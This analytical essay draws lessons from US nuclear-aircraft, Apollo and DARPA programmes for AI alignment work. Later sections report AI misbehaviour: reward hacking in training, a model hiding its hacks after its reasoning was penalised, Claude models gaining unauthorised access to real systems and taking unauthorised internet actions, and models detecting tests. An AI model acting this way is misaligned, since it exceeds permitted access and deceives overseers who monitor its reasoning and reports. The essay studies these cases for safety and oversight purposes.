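GAO identified facilities costing about $17.1 million that the programme had used little or not at all for their intended purposes. The most expensive was an $8.1 million hangar in Idaho for testing nuclear engines and the aircraft that would carry them. Builders started it in September 1957 and had largely finished it by July 1959, the month the Pentagon postponed plans to fly. By October 1962 it had been used only for some incidental storage. In Connecticut, contractors built the shell of a $6.3 million laboratory for testing radiators, then stopped when the Air Force withdrew its research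 from the site. In Georgia, the Air Force paid about $400,000 for two bridges and nearly six miles of unfinished road to a test facility it had cancelled.

The hangar took 22 months to build, whereas the eight objectives lasted about 13 months on average. At that rate, the objective was likely to change before a large building ordered for it was finished.

The Air Force replied that the facilities were essential to the programme and became useless only when the programme ended. One could argue that for the hangar, but the Air Force had abandoned the road and the bridges four years earlier.

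The auditors also found about $3 million of unused design work, for which changes of objective were only partly to blame. Engineers designed an exhaust system for the hangar before doing the necessary tests, then had to redesign it. The AEC allowed $885,000 of design work on test facilities for the indirect cycle to continue after the bomber's cancellation had put the facilities' future in doubt. The AEC had approved an airfield at the Idaho station in 1952, and the Air Force spent another $780,000 planning it. The AEC changed its mind in December 1958, after studying what a crashed reactor might do to the surrounding area. It didn't inform the Pentagon's research director until September 1959, 26 months after the military had asked for a decision. The original approval may have been hasty, but new evidence of danger was a good reason to withdraw it.

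Together, the unused buildings and designs cost about $20 million, or 2 per cent of the programme's budget. That is too little to explain why the programme spent $1,040 million without producing an aircraft. GAO thought nobody could calculate the full effect of the changes. The larger losses were probably in time and half-finished research. For example, the programme spent about $48 million on a liquid-fuel reactor, then dropped it in 1957 because the budget would support only one reactor for the indirect cycle.

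The planned date of the first flight also kept slipping. In 1952, the flight was planned for 1956. By mid-1956 the date was about 1960, by 1957 it was 1963 or 1964, and in 1960 it was 1965. After eight years of work, the first flight was five years away, compared with four when the programme started.

### Whether a steady goal would have produced a useful aircraft

GAO concluded that such a large and complex programme could not reach its goal efficiently without some stability in its objectives. The Defense Department agreed that frequent changes had done considerable damage. GAO did not assess whether the changes were justified, because that was outside the scope of its review. An Air Force official told the auditors that the goal had shifted because the service kept comparing what the technology could do with what its missions required. On that view, the service was right to change the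 goal when the technology fell short.

General Electric's final summary, *Comprehensive Technical Report, General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Thornton and Rothstein, 1962), says that the military withdrew each objective before the company could finish a prototype. It attributes the termination mainly to the lack of a specific military requirement for the aircraft. The company had an obvious interest in blaming the military, but it had also made technical progress. In January 1956 it ran a jet engine entirely on heat from a reactor, and by the end of 1960 it could start two engines without any chemical fuel. It planned to test a flight engine on the ground in December 1962.

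A working engine on the ground was still far from a useful bomber. The first test assembly weighed 80 tons and travelled on a railway dolly, since its designers had not tried to limit its size. It also gave off more gamma radiation than they expected, so an aircraft might have to carry more shielding.

Heat was a harder limit. Clyde Gasser, an Air Force colonel who worked on the programme from its early years, wrote a history of it soon after the cancellation, *A Brief Case History of the Air Force Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Gasser, 2023). He explains that the reactors of the time could supply only enough heat for a fairly modest speed, and that pushing them further risked disaster. Meanwhile, the Air Force kept raising the speed it required. Gasser was convinced that the last design would have flown if work had continued through 1965, though perhaps not competitively. He had helped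 persuade the Air Force to pursue a nuclear bomber, and later wondered whether that had been a mistake.

The aircraft also competed with ballistic missiles, which the Air Force had started work on at about the same time, in 1946. The 1948 study had warned that guided missiles might make a nuclear bomber obsolete within 15 years. By 1961 missiles had much better range and accuracy, and they did not need a crew, a shielded cockpit or a runway where a crash would be acceptable.

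Whether a steady goal would have helped therefore depends on which goal the government had chosen. An order to fly any aircraft on nuclear power by 1965 would have been as easy to check as Kennedy's order to land on the Moon, and a stable programme might well have met it. An order to build a militarily useful aircraft would have been harder to check and to meet, because the aircraft's usefulness depended on how it compared with missiles and ordinary bombers, which kept improving. If the United States had held to the first goal, it could have ended up with a very expensive aircraft that it did not need.

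Herbert York, the Pentagon research director who put off flight in 1959, thought the programme had suffered from too much haste. In his view, its managers had spent most of 13 years and most of $900 million looking for short cuts to an early flight. They had paid for engine machinery, buildings that only a flight programme would need, and experiments on how tyres and oils withstood radiation. Very little of the money had gone into developing a high-performance reactor. York wrote that the programme was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly". According to Gasser, Hyman Rickover, later famous for the Navy's nuclear programme, had already told the aircraft team in the late 1940s to stop studying whole aircraft and concentrate on the reactor, its materials and its shielding.

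If York was right, fixing the goal of early flight in 1952 would have committed the programme to a mistake. But the changes of objective may also have encouraged the short cuts, because managers who expect to lose their funding have good reason to want something in the air quickly. There was no nuclear aircraft programme with a steadier goal for comparison, so we cannot tell from the records how much each cause contributed. The records are strong evidence that changing the goal wasted money and time, but much weaker evidence that it deprived the Air Force of a useful aircraft.

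### NASA without an agreed plan, and a billion dollars for machine intelligence

An agency that has run one successful crash programme may still be unable to start another. On 20 July 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, President George H. W. Bush proposed that NASA return astronauts to the Moon, this time to stay, and then send them to Mars. His speech gave no budget and no date for either landing. NASA spent three months on a plan that drew heavily on its existing space station and shuttle programmes and would have cost roughly $500 billion over two or three decades. The White House's space council wanted cheaper alternatives, and Congress refused most of the money. In 1990 Bush set 2019 as the date for reaching Mars, but this did not win Congress over, and the programme, known as the Space Exploration Initiative, had ended by 1993.

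Thor Hogan's *Mars Wars* (2007) blames a policy process that never produced an option Congress might have accepted. An opinion essay in The New Atlantis points to a longer-standing problem, arguing that once Apollo's urgency had gone, many decisions about human spaceflight depended on keeping people employed at NASA's centres. We can learn little from the initiative about how well Apollo's management methods would have worked a second time, because NASA never got far enough to use them. But it does suggest that those methods cannot supply the political agreement a programme needs before it starts.

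Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt to create machine intelligence. Its planners expected better chips to lead to faster computers, which would run programs that could see, understand speech and reason. Those programs would then control military systems. The planners chose three applications to drive the research: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Each group's schedule depended on advances that other groups had not yet made.

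In *Strategic Computing* (2002), their history of the initiative, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put most of the blame on coordination. They conclude that the goal of machine intelligence gave the research a useful common direction and that the programme produced real technical advances. But the shared goal could not make the separate projects fit together, and they doubt that anything could have. Part of the difficulty was the state of the technology, since no manager can connect a computer-vision program to a vehicle if the program does not yet work.

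DARPA had also partly got round an undefined goal by giving researchers applications they could test. It was easy to see whether a vehicle stayed on the road, even though nobody could say exactly what would count as machine intelligence. However, a vehicle could pass its test without being intelligent in any general sense.

### Why a firm decision cures only one kind of uncertainty

The nuclear aircraft's engineers usually knew what their sponsors wanted at the time. The 1955 requirement, for example, specified a mission, a minimum speed and a target year. But the sponsors kept replacing one objective with another. A president could have solved this problem by choosing one objective and defending its budget, because people already understood what a bomber was.

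An alignment programme could suffer in the same way. A government might fund work on preventing AI takeover for two years, then switch to AI-assisted hacking after a serious attack, and then to biased AI decisions after an election. All three may deserve money, but a team that had spent 18 months building tests for the first would have to abandon them, much as the Air Force abandoned its road in Georgia. A long-term budget and one person with authority over the objective would help a lot.

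A firm decision stops sponsors from changing a goal, but it does not help researchers who cannot yet define one. Suppose a president orders researchers to build an AI system with good values by 2032, and nobody changes the order before then. The researchers would still have no agreed definition of good values and no trusted way to measure them. The order would keep them working towards whatever substitute goal they had chosen, even after the evidence suggested it was wrong.

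A manager therefore needs to know why a goal is changing before trying to keep it fixed. Resisting the change usually makes sense when it comes from a new budget or a quarrel between departments. But when it comes from a result, such as the discovery that no available material would give the bomber its supersonic dash, a programme that resists just spends more money on a mistake.

The nuclear aircraft programme eventually adopted a plan that allowed for this. Early in 1960 the Pentagon decided to continue with both engine cycles until critical tests, due by about 1962, and then take only one to flight. The tests never took place, because the January 1961 budget cut the programme to one engine, without specifying which, and Kennedy ended the programme two months later. An alignment programme could make a similar commitment by writing down at the start which findings would lead it to replace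 its target, and when it would review them.

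## Dividing the system, controlling changes and closing out failures

Apollo's goal stayed fixed from 1961, but its design kept changing. In the two years before the first landing, a single board in Houston considered 1,697 changes to the spacecraft. A careless change or a known fault left unfixed could kill a crew, so NASA kept the boundaries between parts simple, reviewed every change, and explained whatever went wrong on one flight before launching the next.

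### The wires between the rocket and the spacecraft

George Low managed the spacecraft programme in Houston for the last two years before the Moon landing. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, he describes a design rule that he thought NASA discussed too little, which was to minimise the interfaces, or boundaries, between complicated pieces of hardware.

Only about 100 wires joined the Saturn rocket to the Apollo spacecraft, and most of them were for the system that detected emergencies during launch. NASA could not cut the number further because it used backup circuits and powered each function from the part of the vehicle that performed it. In an emergency, for example, relays in the rocket could fire the spacecraft's escape motor using power from the spacecraft's own batteries.

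One person could therefore understand the whole boundary and work out how a change on one side would affect the other. Low guessed that ten times as many wires would have needed a hundred or even a thousand times as many people. He gave no calculation, but arithmetic supports the lower figure. If any two signals might affect each other, 100 wires give 4,950 pairs to check and 1,000 wires give 499,500, about a hundred times as many.

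NASA's engineers recorded their agreements about each boundary in an interface control document. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, explains that these documents gave the design requirements and the limits within which the joined parts had to work. A level A document covered a boundary between two NASA centres, such as the one between Houston's command module and the service tower at the launch site in Florida. A level B document covered a boundary within one centre's work, such as the joint between a rocket stage and the instrument unit.

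Panels of engineers from the centres concerned had to agree on each document's technical content before a board of managers could approve it. In February 1963 the centres decided to pool the documents. That August, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a new review board discussed a standard format and the choice of von Braun's centre in Huntsville to store them. Once a document was approved, each side could build its part without consulting the other about every decision.

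NASA also had to set boundaries between organisations. Houston, the Goddard Space Flight Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory all wanted control of the stations that would track Apollo. In March 1963 Seamans made Goddard responsible for the network's technical operation and gave Houston operational control during Apollo missions. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory kept responsibility for communicating with uncrewed spacecraft.

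### One change, from request to decision

Design, testing and flight overlapped in Apollo, so the programme never reached the ideal point where a design that had passed its tests needed no further changes. NASA relied instead on change control, which it called configuration control.

Low started from the premise that any change is undesirable. He wrote that a change voids all previous test and flight experience, and that even a simple one may have effects far beyond those the first analysis identifies. If a valve has run for 500 hours without leaking and an engineer then fits a better seal, those 500 hours were, strictly speaking, a test of a different valve. The old results are still some evidence about the new valve, but whoever wants the change has to show how much.

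*Moonport* describes how a proposal travelled through Kennedy Space Center, which ran the launches. If Houston wants to move a connector on the command module that technicians reach from the service tower, engineers from both centres discuss it on a joint panel and agree on the new position. Their proposal goes to Kennedy's change board, which circulates a "request for impact", and each department reports whether the new position would disrupt its work. The board also asks what it would cost to alter the tower and when the operations and maintenance crews would need the alteration. The connector can be moved only after the board finds the answers acceptable and notifies the other centres to go ahead.

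Houston had its own hierarchy for controlling spacecraft changes. Panels handled minor hardware changes early in development, along with changes to crew procedures and computer programs. The Apollo Spacecraft Configuration Control Board handled more significant hardware changes, every hardware change after a spacecraft's delivery, and any change to procedures or software that could affect a schedule or a mission. Low chaired the board and had the final say. Its members included the heads of Houston's main technical divisions and the contractors' programme managers, so the people who built the spacecraft had to make their case to those who would operate it.

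The board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, or about every eight days. It considered 1,697 changes, an average of 19 per meeting, and approved 1,341 of them, or 79 per cent. The board was stricter than that rate suggests, because earlier reviews had already removed any proposal that did not seem mandatory for flight safety. The 356 changes it turned down were ones that somebody had considered essential. It examined small changes as closely as large ones, giving a detailed technical review to both the new hatch that followed the Apollo 1 fire and a small piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's ballpoint pen.

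Low later reviewed the 90 meetings and found few decisions, if any, that he would make differently. He was judging his own work after a success, and the wider system had not always run so smoothly. NASA had borrowed both the system and General Samuel Phillips from the Air Force, and Phillips issued the manual in May 1964. Kennedy Space Center had trouble fitting the rules to a programme already under way and did not announce plans to adopt them until September 1965. By 1968 the backlog of interface documents awaiting approval worried NASA's managers. Boeing investigated in May and found that the documents contained irrelevant material and that the complicated processing wasted time. Kennedy overhauled its procedures and cleared the backlog before the first crewed flight in October.

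### Explaining every failure before the next flight

Engineers found many faults on the ground. Before a component went into a spacecraft, testers shook it and exposed it to heat and cold. The conditions had to be harsh enough to reveal a badly soldered joint, but not so harsh that they weakened a good one. Five per cent of components failed the vibration test and 10.3 per cent failed the thermal test, although all were otherwise ready to install. That comes to roughly 950 failures in 11,447 vibration tests and 3,685 thermal tests. Low thought that if these failures had happened in flight, the country would very likely still have been waiting for its first landing.

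The first five crewed flights, from Apollo 7 to Apollo 11, all met their objectives but still produced a total of 116 anomalies. NASA's engineers had to understand each anomaly, and correct it where necessary, before the next launch. They usually had only about six weeks. Technicians also loaded some of the propellants a month before launch, which severely limited any later changes to the spacecraft.

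Low gives an example from Apollo 10, which flew to the Moon in May 1969 without landing. The spacecraft carried three fuel cells, which made electricity from hydrogen and oxygen, and it could get home on one. A critical temperature in the cells normally held steady somewhere between 155 and 165 degrees Fahrenheit. During several orbits of the Moon, it swung up and down far enough to set off an alarm. The swings did no harm on that flight, but until engineers knew the cause, they could not be sure later swings would be as small.

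The cells' maker, Pratt & Whitney, worked on the problem with NASA and North American, which built the command module. They found that small, isolated temperature disturbances were common. They then did a stability analysis to work out whether a disturbance would die away or keep itself going. They also measured how the cell responded to changes, then ran a complete fuel cell to check the results. A small disturbance could start the oscillation if the cell was supplying enough power at a low enough temperature, but the swings would never grow larger than those on Apollo 10. With that information, NASA could write a procedure for stopping the swings.

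The work took weeks. Low thought that a similar task might have taken a year or more as a research assignment, though he had no slower version to compare it with. The problem suited quick work because the engineers needed to know only whether the oscillation could grow and how to stop it, which didn't require a complete theory of fuel cells. They could also test their answer on a fuel cell on the ground.

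### What a model has instead of wires

An AI model has no equivalent of the 100 wires. A developer can draw a boundary around the computers that run it, but not around its knowledge of chemistry or its willingness to lie. Training that improves one ability changes numbers that other abilities also depend on. When researchers let a specially prepared model learn to cheat on realistic coding exercises, it also did worse on all their tests for misalignment, although the exercises had rewarded only the cheating. Reviewers of a new round of training therefore can't list what it touches, as Apollo's engineers could for a new connector, and have to assume that it may affect everything.

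Low's premise therefore fits models even better than it fitted spacecraft, but developers follow it only in part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in the company's newer models, and it bases this partly on experience with earlier ones. Under Low's rule, that evidence stopped counting when Anthropic trained a new model. But applying the rule so strictly would discard useful information, since a model trained in almost the same way as its predecessor will probably resemble it. To judge how closely, a developer needs a full record of what it changed, which configuration control provides. The report also relies on tests of the new models and acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

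Apollo's component tests carry over less well. NASA tested every manufactured item because two components built to the same drawing might differ in their soldering. Copies of a model are identical, so only the design needs testing. Apollo's experience suggests testing the design many times, because NASA ran so many component tests that they sometimes exposed design faults a single earlier test had missed. Unlike a component, however, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. METR (2026) warned in a March review of another Anthropic report that this may weaken the results of alignment tests.

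A developer can control the process around the model: the training data and settings, the information each part of the training system receives, the evaluations, the monitoring and the decision to release. People designed these things, so a developer can document how each is supposed to work and require a review before anyone changes it.

### A penalty that reached the wrong text

A mistake at Google shows why this kind of control matters. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to "reward hack", or get a good score through a shortcut that the task's designers did not want. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026)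 gives the results.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61 per cent |
| Features of solutions that go with hacking | Rose by 26 per cent |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

The model's solutions looked more like hacks than before, and more of the hacks went unmentioned in its reasoning. A manager who tracked only how often the model mentioned hacking would have reported a large improvement. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had removed the grader's view of the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the faulty run. That run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages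 may not hold elsewhere.

In Apollo's terms, this was an interface fault. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the reasoning should never have reached the penalty. A single person can understand that boundary, unlike the model's behaviour. An engineer could describe it in a sentence and write an automatic check to enforce it. If somebody had proposed the change, a request for impact would have gone to the people who monitor the reasoning, and they would have had good reason to object. But nobody did, and a review board can only consider the changes people bring to it. To catch accidental changes, a developer also has to compare the running system with its approved description.

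Anthropic has had similar trouble. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several lapses from the company's August report, including exposing written reasoning to grading pressure and training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes another, in which filters for biological weapons were off for 11 months, during which there were 133 million exchanges with contractors. Somebody could have found this at any time by checking the setting against an approved list, which requires no advance in alignment research.

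Such checks work only for properties that somebody has thought to check. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not yet exist.

### Looking for the cause of a break-in

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

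Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for other cases. The company had found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a batch that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the search found no other incident as serious. The search was far larger than anything NASA could have done by hand, but it relied on a model from the same family as the ones under investigation.

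It was harder to explain why the models had behaved as they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in documents about earlier models, so on Apollo they would have counted as open failures. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had earlier sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, that attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals. A misconfiguration cannot explain a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

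Anthropic could correct a faulty test environment much as NASA corrected a faulty component. But the fuel-cell engineers could also show that the oscillation would never exceed a certain size, and nobody can yet show a similar limit for motivated reasoning. A developer can retrain the model and watch for a repeat, but it cannot close out the failure as fully as NASA did.

### Reviewers from outside

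A company's own review board may share the company's blind spots or its wish to release a product. NASA headquarters had a related concern in 1962, when it hired General Electric to assess reliability and help ensure that the rocket and spacecraft worked together. NASA's centres welcomed help with testing but resisted having a contractor tell them how to assemble their vehicles. A General Electric manager recalled that people in Houston "considered us Headquarters spies". The contract eventually called for almost 1,000 people, more than half of whom designed and assembled test equipment.

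AI companies have also begun to let in outsiders, on a much smaller scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The full report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and this part makes eight main claims. METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, more because of the models' limited abilities than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

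METR disclosed the limits of its review, which was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore test the company's reasoning but not most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Outside criticism can also lead a company to revise its case. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the company to update the public version.

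For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had more access and saw extensive private data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks were low but thought the July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The public cannot check much of the evidence for that judgement.

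According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that such an arrangement could not work. He wrote that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. He also questioned METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

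The lack of authority seems the most serious of these objections. Apollo's change board was not independent either, since its chairman ran the programme and the contractors had seats on it. But its members knew the hardware in detail and could refuse a change. METR can criticise a model's release but cannot stop it. A government programme could give outside reviewers the power to stop a release and the right to see commercial secrets, which they would not be allowed to publish.

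### When to freeze a method

Change control gives the first approved method an advantage, even when that method is wrong, if every change counts as undesirable until someone justifies it. This risk matters more in research than in engineering.

Google's run suggests that graders should not penalise reasoning for mentioning cheating. The penalty sounds sensible, though, and if an alignment programme had adopted it early on, its charts would have shown talk of cheating going down. A researcher who wanted to drop the penalty would then have had to argue against an approved method that appeared to be working.

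Apollo reduced this danger by tightening its controls as the design became clearer. *Chariots for Apollo* records that in 1963 numerous pages of NASA's specification book were stamped "TBD" ("to be determined"), because nobody had studied many of the systems closely enough to say what they should do. Most of the spacecraft board's work came in the last two years before the landing. Von Braun called a project's schedule its "holy gospel", but according to *The Saturn Management Concept* (Bilstein, 1974), his team fixed the schedule only after comparing many ideas and consulting outsiders. Eberhard Rees, who later succeeded von Braun, thought no static management system would suffice for a large development project.

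Much of alignment research is still closer to the pages stamped "TBD". A programme could let researchers try a new training method on a small model without asking a board, as long as they recorded the settings, but require a full review before anyone used the method on a model intended for real work. Google learned about the effect of its penalty from a small run. A board that approved every such run in detail might have prevented both the accident and the discovery, although a deliberate experiment could have taught Google the same thing.

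The full review would have to come before a company's own staff start using a model, not just before its public release. In its report, Anthropic considers customers' use of its models less likely to cause catastrophic harm than use inside the company, where a model may help to build its successor.

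## Working to a deadline and testing the whole system at once

NASA could hold a rocket on the pad until engineers had explained the last flight's faults, but each week of delay left less time before its end-of-decade deadline. The deadline affected how managers planned the work and, more surprisingly, how they tested the rocket. It also encouraged people to accept risks they might otherwise have questioned.

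### Working back from the launch

In any large project, some tasks have to wait for others. Planners call the longest chain of such tasks the critical path, because it determines the earliest date the project can finish. A week lost on the critical path delays the whole project by a week, whereas a week lost elsewhere may not matter. The path also changes as people finish tasks. Fleming's group had found that Apollo's critical path in 1961 ran through land and buildings. By the summer of 1968, the main worry was the lunar module, NASA's name for the lander.

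George Mueller, who replaced Holmes as head of crewed spaceflight in 1963, applied this thinking to deliveries. His memo of 31 October, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963), gave each rocket and spacecraft a "latest allowable" delivery date as well as a launch date. The first Saturn V, the rocket for the Moon flights, was to fly in January 1967, so its spacecraft had to reach Florida by May 1966 and the rocket itself by June. A factory manager in California could therefore see the latest acceptable delivery date years in advance. Mueller also built in some slack, because he wanted a schedule that NASA had a good chance of meeting or beating. He thought actual flights could take place several months before the official dates.

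Even so, the first Saturn V flew ten months late, on 9 November 1967. NASA reached the Moon on time because Mueller had also cut the number of flights it would need.

### Mueller's all-up decision

The same memo called for "all-up" flights as early as possible, meaning the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages working and a complete spacecraft on top. Von Braun's team in Huntsville was used to testing in steps. On the earlier Saturn I, they had flown the first stage with dead weight above it and added a live second stage only after the first had proved reliable.

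In a chapter of *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun recalled that the idea sounded reckless to him and his colleagues, who had learned the hard way not to make more than one major change between flights. Engineers know where to look first when a rocket with one new part fails, but if three untried stages fly together, they may not know which one caused a failure. Under the plan that Mueller replaced, NASA would have bought about 20 Saturn Vs, flown at least ten of them without a crew, and attempted a landing on perhaps the seventeenth.

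Part of Mueller's argument was that a rocket with water in place of its upper stages would bend and fly differently from the real one. It would be much shorter, because liquid hydrogen takes up far more room than the same weight of water. NASA could fill the dummy tanks with hydrogen, but then it might as well fly working stages. Mueller had also worked for a company that helped the Air Force develop the Minuteman missile, the first to use all-up testing. According to *Moonport*, he wanted to minimise "dead-end" tests of hardware that would never fly in that form.

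Mueller gave another reason in a 2011 interview with Klesius in *A&S Interview*. He said a programme will lose a stage at some point anyway, and an all-up flight at least offers a chance of getting all the data from one launch instead of four or five. He also said there was no other way to finish on schedule. Von Braun's people appealed to Seamans, who heard them out and told them they had better talk to Mueller.

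Von Braun later agreed that NASA could not have landed a crew in 1969 without all-up testing, and Mueller's schedule supports him. It put later flights two months apart, so a seventeenth Saturn V would have flown in December 1969 if nothing had gone wrong. But the first flew ten months late, and with that delay the landing would probably have missed Kennedy's deadline. With all-up testing, the third Saturn V took a crew to the Moon and the sixth took the crew that landed.

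### What NASA tested on the ground

An all-up flight can teach engineers a lot if they have already found most of the faults on the ground. Engineers at Huntsville built a stand that held down the first stage while its five engines ran at their full combined thrust of 7.5 million pounds. They also simulated whole flights electronically to see how the rocket would respond if it hit a jet stream or lost an engine. They ran all the main subsystems together on another rig, which had replica propellant tanks they could fill, pressurise and drain.

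Low thought that the depth and breadth of testing did more than anything else to make the spacecraft reliable. Besides testing components, engineers ran 40 parachute drop tests of spacecraft and 100 tests in which a command module hit land or water. They also tested the spacecraft for more than 3,400 hours in chambers that reproduced the vacuum and temperatures of space.

The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, also flew with all its stages live from the first launch. Its first stage had 30 engines, and its designers, short of time and money, never built a stand to fire them all together. They also could not test every engine separately, because each engine could fire only once, so they tested a sample from each batch and flew the rest. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and every flight failed while the first stage was still burning. The second rocket fell back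 and destroyed its launch pad.

The N1 had other problems too. The Soviet programme started later and had less money, its leading designers quarrelled, and its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died in 1966. But the N1's failures make it hard to credit Apollo's success to all-up flights alone. The N1's engineers used flights to find out how 30 engines behaved together, which a test stand could have shown at much lower cost.

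### The fire and the schedule

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their flight, Apollo 1, was less than four weeks away. Ordinary materials burn fiercely in pure oxygen, which filled the cabin at slightly more than normal air pressure. The crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel.

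NASA's review board concluded that an electrical arc had probably started the fire. It listed the conditions that led to the disaster, including the oxygen, the amount of flammable material in the cabin, vulnerable wiring and poor means of escape. The board did not list the schedule, but it found signs of hurry. When North American delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering orders were still outstanding, and 623 more followed. General Phillips had complained to the company about delays and poor quality more than a year before the fire. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule and had shut out the problems they saw every day.

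A Senate committee put more blame on overconfidence. NASA had used pure oxygen for years without a fire in space, and people had stopped thinking of it as dangerous. Schedule pressure and overconfidence probably reinforced each other, since a manager in a hurry has a reason to believe a familiar risk is small. However, an extra year would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask what would happen in a cabin fire.

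### From Apollo 4 to the landing

NASA flew no astronauts for the next 20 months while it redesigned the command module, but it made the first three flights in this sequence, all uncrewed, during that time.

| Flight | Date | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | First Saturn V, and the heat shield at the speed of a return from the Moon |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | Lunar module, uncrewed, in Earth orbit |
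| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | Second Saturn V |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | First crew, 11 days in Earth orbit without a lunar module |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Crew in lunar orbit without a lunar module |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Crew flies both craft in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Crew flies both craft around the Moon without landing |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Landing |

Apollo 4 went almost perfectly, but NASA repeated the test without a crew. If it had taken the first success as proof, it might have put a crew on Apollo 6, which suffered major failures from defects that had not been apparent on the first flight. The rocket shook violently along its length, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage would not restart. Engineers ran extensive ground tests and changed the hardware before another Saturn V flew.

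NASA had meant to use that next flight, Apollo 8, to test the lunar module in Earth orbit with a crew, but by August 1968 the module was late and was giving trouble during checks in Florida. Waiting for it would have taken months. The command and service modules, which carried the crew to the Moon and back, had done well in tests. Data from uncrewed probes had shown that navigating around the Moon would be harder than expected, so NASA could learn something by going early. Low's team provisionally decided to send a crew into lunar orbit without the lander, and NASA confirmed the plan after Apollo 7 succeeded. Mueller told Klesius that he had spent about four months that summer looking for every way the flight could fail.

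The new order kept the programme moving, but it carried a risk because Apollo 8 had no lunar module. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by using their lunar module as a lifeboat.

NASA sometimes chose the slower option. After Apollo 9, its managers considered going straight to a landing but decided that too much was still unknown, such as how the lunar module would behave far from Earth and whether it could meet the command module in lunar orbit. Low describes the principle as gaining as much new experience as possible on each flight without asking too much of the equipment or the people. A step could also be too small, exposing a crew to the usual dangers of spaceflight without bringing the landing any closer.

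### Did Apollo really skip no step?

"Moonshot Safety", a 2026 essay subtitled *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, presents Apollo as a model for AI companies. Its author writes that NASA skipped no step, redefined no milestone to suit the schedule, and halted the programme for 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. The author contrasts this with the Soviets, who "did not stop after their failures" and never reached the Moon.

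The record does not support most of this. Mueller's decision removed perhaps ten flights from the plan before the rocket had flown. NASA had also planned to fly both craft in a higher Earth orbit before going to the Moon, but dropped that flight when it reordered the missions in 1968. As for milestones, Mueller had told planners in 1963 to assume two successful flights before a crew flew. The Saturn V's first flight succeeded and its second had major failures, but NASA put a crew on the third. Its engineers had good evidence from ground tests that they had fixed the faults, but they had not had a second successful flight.

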